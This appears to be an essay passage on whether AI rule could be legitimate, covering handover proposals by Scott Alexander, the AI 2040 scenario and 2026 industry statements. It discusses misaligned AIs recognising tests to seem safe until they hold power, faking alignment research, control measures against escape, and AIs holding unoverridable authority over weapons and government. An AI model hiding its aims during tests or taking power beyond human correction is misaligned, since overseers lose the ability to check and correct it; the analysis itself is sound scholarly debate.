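Rost probably overstates how common incomprehensibility would be. People can often check an answer they couldn't have found, as students do with a mathematical proof. Rost also considers the objection that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory, and replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. That answers the objection, but it doesn't show that a follower of Raz has to accept all the tests.

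*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will (2025)* argues that the gap in intelligence between an AI ruler and the people it governs would damage authorisation. People can authorise a ruler conditionally when they are roughly the ruler's equals, but nobody would feel qualified to resist a judgement that everyone thought superintelligent. People do reject expert advice, though, and voters can dismiss a government without proving that they are cleverer. The danger seems real if voters stop believing that they have the right to do so.

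### Belief, contract and consent

People might also refuse to accept an AI that met every philosophical test. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense and separates it from alignment. A perfectly benevolent AI could still face a crisis of legitimacy if people didn't think it had a right to rule them. Abiri cites social media as a precedent, since people gained far more ways to speak but still asked why a few companies should set the rules.

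Abiri proposes making the rules in institutions that people already recognise, stating them in familiar terms, and giving people a real chance to challenge decisions. Where a system can't explain each decision, it could publish stable principles and send short letters giving reasons. These measures might well make people more willing to accept an AI. They would support its right to rule only if the recognised institutions actually controlled it, because even a conqueror with no right to rule can give people reasons for its decisions.

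Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, compare the present use of AI in government with five theories of why people should obey a state, and find that it falls short of all five. They treat AI as a tool people use to exercise power. The results vary more from theory to theory when the same theories are applied to an AI that rules by itself, competently and openly.

Hobbes's standard would be the easiest for an AI to meet, since he asked only that a ruler keep the peace under a covenant. John Locke required known, standing laws that protect people's rights, which an AI could provide, but he also thought of rulers as trustees whom the people may remove. For Rousseau, people are free under a law only if they made it themselves, so they would not be free under taxes set by a machine, however good the taxes were. John Rawls wanted reasons that all citizens could accept. An AI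 might supply them, but his principles of justice also include equal political liberties, which subjects with no political power would lack.

Robert Nozick thought a state may do little more than protect people and enforce their contracts, and he compared taxes on earnings to forced labour. On his view, no government should impose redistributive taxes, even if an AI could do it brilliantly.

### What competence and openness would settle

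If an AI governs very well and ordinary people can follow its reasons, some of the objections no longer apply, but others still do.

| Objection | With a competent and transparent AI |
|---|---|
| People can't understand its decisions | Gone |
| Nobody can tell whether it governs well | Gone where the results are easy to measure; weaker elsewhere |
| It may have hidden biases | Much weaker |
| Its makers stand above everyone else | Remains if they still control it, though people can now see how |
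| It can interfere in people's lives at will | Remains |
| People have no share in governing | Remains |
| Nobody authorised it | Remains |

Danaher's fifth premise requires both understanding and participation, so it falls on both sides of this division. Transparency gives people understanding but not participation. A citizen could read a clear account of why her taxes had gone up and still have no way to do anything about it.

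The remaining objections may not always be decisive. If an AI could prevent a famine that the elected government was about to cause, most people would want it to act. Lazar accepts that a sufficiently important purpose can outweigh a lack of authority. But that would justify the act without giving the AI a right to rule, just as a hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin without becoming its owner.

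Authorisation could meet most of these objections. If voters put the AI in charge of taxes for five years and could dismiss it sooner, they would have a share in governing and a check on its power. But by the override test, such an AI would be an official. It could become sovereign only if the voters gave up the power to dismiss it. On Lazar's account, it is hard to see how that decision could bind their children, who would live under a ruler they had never authorised and could not remove.

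## Proposals to hand government to AI, and the objections

Some people hope that voters will give up the power to dismiss an AI government once an AI deserves that trust. Handover is the deliberate transfer of governing power from humans to AI systems thought to be aligned, meaning their aims and conduct match what the people they serve want or would endorse. Support for handover, called handoverism, became a public controversy in autumn 2026, after the American essayist Scott Alexander defended it in October on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

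Handoverism is easy to confuse with successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth whatever humans want. Some successionists would accept human extinction. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that describes humanity as a "bootloader", the small program that loads a computer's operating system and then hands control to it. Scott Alexander calls successionism very bad. He says handoverists, by contrast, put human interests first and think that aligned AIs in control might serve those interests well.

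If the AI governed badly, a handoverist would want the power back, while a successionist might not mind. This difference would matter to the people living under the AI only if they could still take the power back.

### The state as a service provider

Scott Alexander thinks handing government to AI sounds strange mainly to people who see the state as the highest expression of a nation's life, and so think its leader should be one of their own. He prefers what he calls the liberal view, that the state exists to help individuals reach their goals by providing services such as public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people do, cities would eventually automate the job. He argues that countries should likewise automate legislating if robot legislators provided order and coordination better than human ones.

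This is a reasonable argument that legislators need not be human, but a much weaker one that nobody should be able to dismiss them. A town can replace its rubbish company if it leaves bags in the street, which is a large part of why hiring one is safe. Liberals since Locke have usually wanted people to have the same power over governments. The comparison with rubbish collection therefore supports making an AI an official, but not a sovereign.

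Residents also mostly agree on what they want from a rubbish company, but legislators have to choose between, for example, a hospital and a flood wall. People who disagree about that choice will disagree about which legislator is "better".

### Soldiers, a president and delegates

Scott Alexander describes five versions of handover, from weakest to strongest. The first, which he calls "Kemalist AI", is a response to the danger of AI-enabled coups. He considers who should command the AI soldiers. A president who commands them alone can stage a coup whenever he likes. If every order needs the agreement of the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, they can set up an oligarchy together. Requiring 51% of voters to approve each order with private digital keys would prevent this, but he doubts any country would adopt it. He concludes that the soldiers themselves should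 be loyal to democracy, as human soldiers mostly are.

Whoever can retrain the AI soldiers keeps the override. If a general can do it, plotters need to win over only that general. If nobody can, the soldiers can refuse any order and nobody can cancel the refusal, so by the override test they are supreme over the use of force, even if they never give an order. Alexander accepts that this is a form of handover. He thinks it is more final than the present arrangement but otherwise much like it, since governments already depend on what human soldiers believe.

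A bigger difference is that human soldiers argue with one another, retire, and have relatives in the crowd. Copies of one model would probably all reach the same conclusion about whether the president had broken the constitution, so they could all make the same mistake at once.

The Turkish history behind the word "Kemalist" isn't very reassuring either. Turkey's army long regarded itself as the guardian of the republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded, and it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 in the republic's name. AI soldiers loyal to democracy would also have to decide when an elected government had stopped being democratic, for example whether a president who postponed an election for three months after an earthquake was carrying out a coup.

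In the second version, "President Claude", a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president. Alexander imagines a 2028 ballot with four well-known politicians and a perfectly aligned Claude 10, a future version of Anthropic's model. He stipulates that it is cleverer than the other candidates, cannot lie, has no selfish aims, and has policies closer to the voter's own than any of theirs. He asks what reason a voter would still have to reject it. He anticipates the objection that no such machine exists and asks readers to accept the assumption.

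If they do, a vote for Claude 10 seems reasonable, because it would be an official like any other president. Congress could remove it, courts could annul its orders, and voters could choose somebody else four years later. But unless the amendment prevented it, Anthropic could retrain the president after the election, leaving voters with a president they hadn't chosen. The second version also assumes that the country has already adopted the first, so if Congress impeached the AI president, it might have to rely on AI soldiers trained in nearly the same way as the president to enforce the decision.

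The third version, "Parliament of Angels", gives every citizen an AI delegate. The citizen trains it by writing essays, answering a questionnaire, or naming a favourite political commentator and the few points on which they differ. The delegate then votes as the citizen would if they were better informed and could spend thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's delegates. Alexander offers this as a way to avoid both corrupt representatives and voters who are too busy to read a measure in full, as a delegate would. He illustrates the problem of busy voters with a Californian ballot measure called the End Homelessness Act, which gives one cent to ending homelessness and $10 billion to the interest group behind it.

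Citizens can overrule their delegates and vote directly, so the people remain sovereign as long as enough of them notice what their delegates are doing. Suppose ten million delegates pass a bill by 5.2 million votes to 4.8 million. Citizens can reverse the result if just over 200,000 people on the winning side, about one in 26, switch their votes. That could easily happen with a bill to close hospitals, but hardly anybody would look at one about drainage standards. It is also unclear what a citizen gets back if she cancels a vote her delegate has already traded for somebody else's support on schools.

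AI delegates would copy their owners' rankings, so majority votes could still form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. But the delegates might be better than their owners at finding a compromise.

### A night watchman and a god

The fourth version listed in *‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) is "Night Watchman", named after an old term for the kind of minimal state that Nozick defended. An AI government of this kind would stop invasions and coups and leave schools, taxes and hospitals to people.

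An AI that guards against coups would govern much less than an AI president, but it would be closer to a sovereign. It can't reliably stop a coup if the plotters can switch it off first, and they could capture any switch the government holds. It therefore works best if nobody can override it, which would give it the final say on violence and on what counts as a threat. To stay effective, it would also have to prevent anyone from building an AI that could defeat it, so it might end up policing the whole computer industry.

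The fifth version is called "God". Teslo quotes Scott Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would let it choose its own direction and humanity's. People would simply tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander seems to favour this version.

In this version, no human can override the AI, and it would be sovereign over everything. It might consult people constantly, or even restore elections if it concluded that people wanted to govern themselves, but they would hold that power only by its permission, as a town does under a royal charter. The comparison with service providers no longer fits, because people don't hire a builder permanently, let him do whatever he likes, and give up the power to dismiss him.

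### Who would hold the missiles in *AI 2040*

The most detailed account of a handover is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, led to either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group published *AI 2040* in July 2026 and described it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of it but is not a co-author, gives his own explanation of the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

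In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They then jointly raise the limit on AI capabilities, pausing in the mid-2030s, when AIs roughly match the most brilliant humans. Huge numbers of these AIs spend several years working out how to align their successors. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the "sovereignty layer" and keep the "policy layer" for themselves.

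The American president and the leader of China would still make day-to-day decisions. But if somebody attempted a coup or tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* adds that control of infrastructure and the armed forces would also pass to AIs, provided they had proved safe.

Scott Alexander's main reason for a handover is that the agreement with China may not last. He points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Either side might also have hidden the missing 1.5% of chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret AI could use those chips to become powerful enough for a decisive advantage in a little over ten years. Alexander argues that once the AIs are aligned, the remaining dangers come from humans, so the AIs should have the final say over the weapons.

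"Sovereignty layer" is an accurate name for what the AIs would receive, because if the president and the AI disagreed about a launch, the AI would prevail and nobody could overrule it. Tuck found in Rousseau an arrangement where the people sleep while officials govern. *AI 2040* reverses this arrangement, since people would govern while the AI slept until there was an emergency.

Humans might not keep as much of the policy layer as the scenario suggests. To decide whether there is a good reason for a launch, an AI has to judge wars, and Bodin listed making war and peace among the powers of a sovereign. A president who had promised to defend an ally could keep that promise only if the AI agreed. Other governments would know this and want to negotiate with the AI.

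There might also be more than one sovereign. Scott Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values, or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then settle their conflicts through economic bargaining that humans couldn't follow.

### Consent and self-determination

An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he didn't prefer rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but that he could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. Teslo objects that people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer chose. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or how most of humanity would give its consent.

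This objection has little force against an elected AI president, since amending the American constitution requires approval from three-quarters of the states. It is much stronger against *AI 2040*, where the United States and China make the agreement and other countries join later as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". These countries get a share of the wealth, but a Kenyan would live under AIs that two foreign governments had approved.

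One reply is that people don't control the direction of civilisation now. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, considers this in *The Silent Consensus*, a Hyperdimensional essay giving his personal views. He agrees that nobody steers the world from the top, but says that humans collectively still have primacy because no other species seriously competes with them for resources, and he doesn't want to give that up. He thinks a cleverer machine shouldn't take away a citizen's standing, just as a neighbour with better judgement doesn't.

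Ball also appeals to history, saying that humans built civilisation and are its stewards. This does more to explain why people care about keeping control than to show that they would use it well. His point about the neighbour is better, and resembles Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss.

Scott Alexander would answer that keeping human rulers has risks too. He thinks fifty more years of politics getting worse at its recent rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or annihilation, which would leave people with no self-determination to protect. The argument depends heavily on that forecast, and countries have recovered from terrible politics before under human rulers.

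Consent may also be worth less if people have grown used to leaving things to AI. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) discusses the godlike AI alongside much smaller examples, including a talk whose slides Claude had obviously written and a friend who used Claude to set a record in the video game Pokémon Blue, although he had never raced it. Someone who has relied on AI in this way for twenty years might vote to let it govern without feeling that she was giving anything up.

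### Checking before the transfer

Teslo also asks how anyone could determine that an AI was benevolent. This question is more pressing for handover than for most uses of AI because a mistake may be irreversible. A city can replace an AI that controls its traffic lights badly, but a country that discovers its AI sovereign is misaligned may be unable to do anything about it.

Developers mostly test a model by putting it in various situations and watching what it does. But an AI that was seeking power for its own purposes would have a good reason to behave well until it had that power, if it could tell a test from real use. In late 2026, AI companies reported in their system cards, the reports they publish about new models, that leading models sometimes showed signs of recognising when they were being tested. This makes a good test result less informative, though it doesn't prove that a model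 is hiding anything.

Suppose people initially think an AI is as likely to be misaligned as aligned. An aligned AI passes every test, and so does a misaligned one that can recognise tests. A misaligned AI that can't recognise them has a 10% chance of failing each one. The table gives the probability that the AI is aligned after it has passed every test so far.

| Tests passed | If no misaligned AI recognises tests | If one in five misaligned AIs recognises every test |
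|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 74% | 68% |
| 30 | 96% | 81% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 83% |

In the last column the probability never rises above five in six, however many tests the AI passes. Only a different kind of evidence could raise it further, such as direct inspection of the model's workings.

*AI 2040* combines tests with other precautions. Its AIs work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and people read their written reasoning. Researchers also build some misaligned AIs on purpose, to see what they do and whether they could escape. These precautions let people get useful work out of AIs they don't fully trust. Scott Alexander admits a bootstrapping problem, because those same AIs do the alignment research and might fake it.

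A handover would also remove the safeguards on an AI, so people would need to know beforehand that it is aligned. The best outcome hoped for in Astral Codex Ten is a more mathematical kind of AI that researchers could prove to be aligned, or at least willing to accept correction. A proof would be far better than a test because it could cover situations nobody had tried. But it would show only that the AI met a written definition, and somebody would have to define "serves people well" without a mistake. Willingness to accept correction is easier to define, but an AI that its operators can always correct isn't sovereign, so a proof of this kind would be an argument for keeping the override.

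Defenders of a handover can reply that nobody has ever had such proof about a human ruler. American presidents get control of nuclear weapons after winning an election, and some have been bad choices. But presidents leave office, so a bad choice of president is less dangerous than a bad choice of permanent ruler.

Delay is also risky, because a human government might start a nuclear war while the researchers are still checking. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if that year's research lowers the chance of a disastrous transfer by more than the chance of an equally bad disaster under human rule during the year. If the yearly risk under human rule is 0.5%, people should wait while a year of research cuts the risk of a bad transfer from 17% to 15%, but not when it only cuts it from 1.2% to 1.1%. This assumes that a good transfer would end the other dangers. Nobody can estimate these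 numbers with any precision, so the rule is more useful for seeing what the two sides disagree about than for choosing a date.

### Taking power back

A handover might not have to be permanent. People could keep their parliaments and ministries and ask for their power back later, and an aligned AI might even return it unasked. But an institution can still formally exist after the people in it have forgotten how to do its work.

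Reviewing an AI's decisions isn't enough to maintain the skill of making them. A finance minister who reads the AI's budget every year gets practice in judging budgets, but not in writing one by a deadline with half the figures missing. Governments would probably give the AI the hardest decisions first, since mistakes in those do the most harm, but officials used to develop their judgement by making those decisions. The decline would be hard to see, because the minister's questions might still sound sensible for years. Paying people to practise would also look more wasteful as the AI got better at governing.

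A country could deal with this by making people practise governing anyway, as airlines do with pilots in simulators. A human cabinet might run one province all the time, or the whole country for one month a year. Voters would have to accept worse government during that month so that people could still govern if they ever needed to.

The division of powers in *AI 2040* would preserve many of these skills, since humans would still make policy. But they would lose practice in commanding armed forces, a skill they would need if they ever had to take control back from an AI that refused to give it up. An aligned AI would presumably return power when asked, so people would need their own forces only if the check on its alignment had failed.

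### What company leaders said in late 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills attributed this to people familiar with internal discussions. Mills also mentioned a company slide from several years earlier, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often called for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

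Mills listed remarks by Amodei that critics see as friendly to handover. In February, Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In 2024, he suggested that AI systems might lead scientific research and give humans instructions. In an essay that year, he described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

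Amodei answered the same day in a statement that the business news site NDTV Profit published in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised better or faster decisions, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI", which he called a terrible idea.

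He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said he had mixed views on automating those tasks. He doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision. He also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products much like Anthropic's.

Two of those rivals had publicly opposed a handover. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said earlier in November, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". In the remarks Mills quotes, neither explained how people would keep control.

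Williams (2026) disputes Amodei's denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh lists one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, as expecting a "handoff", based on a 2025 interview. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety support handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote her essay, so the figure is probably an impression from conversations.

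Most of the remarks Mills collected are consistent with Amodei's denial because they concern tasks, and a country can let software drive its ambulances and still govern itself. The passage about distributing resources is harder to reconcile with the denial, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But Amodei presented it as one possibility and said that the AIs' standards could come from human values. The report about Anthropic's staff could also be accurate without being evidence of what Amodei thinks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the companies closely, found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements.

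### Rejecting handover without a plan

Mowshowitz makes a different complaint about all of the companies. He argues that their leaders have no better way to deal with superintelligence than a handover, even though they know people don't want one. Every alternative he has seen either involves something worse or would soon collapse. The only other plan he considers no worse than a handover is not to build superintelligent AI.

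In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues from the other side but concedes much of this. He says there is a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that humans will lose their primacy, by which he means that hardly anybody can describe a plausible alternative, not that everybody welcomes it. He despises the idea but admits that it is difficult to explain how people could stay in control alongside machines far more intelligent than they are. He also warns his own side not to take comfort in calling AI a mere tool.

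One suggested alternative is that companies could use trusted AIs to watch the others, but the watchers would have to stay ahead of the AIs they watch, which probably requires a limit on how fast AI improves. Parekh expects billions of AIs working for eight billion people instead of one or two in charge. That might prevent any single AI from becoming sovereign, though somebody would still have to command the army.

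Opponents of handover still need a plan, and supporters still need a way to confirm that an AI is aligned. Delay has an advantage over an irreversible transfer because people who wait can still change their minds. That advantage lasts only as long as governments can stop their rivals from building superintelligence first. Astral Codex Ten reckons that an agreement between the United States and China should achieve its aims within a decade or two, before it breaks down or a hidden project catches up. Opponents of handover would have about that long to find an alternative.
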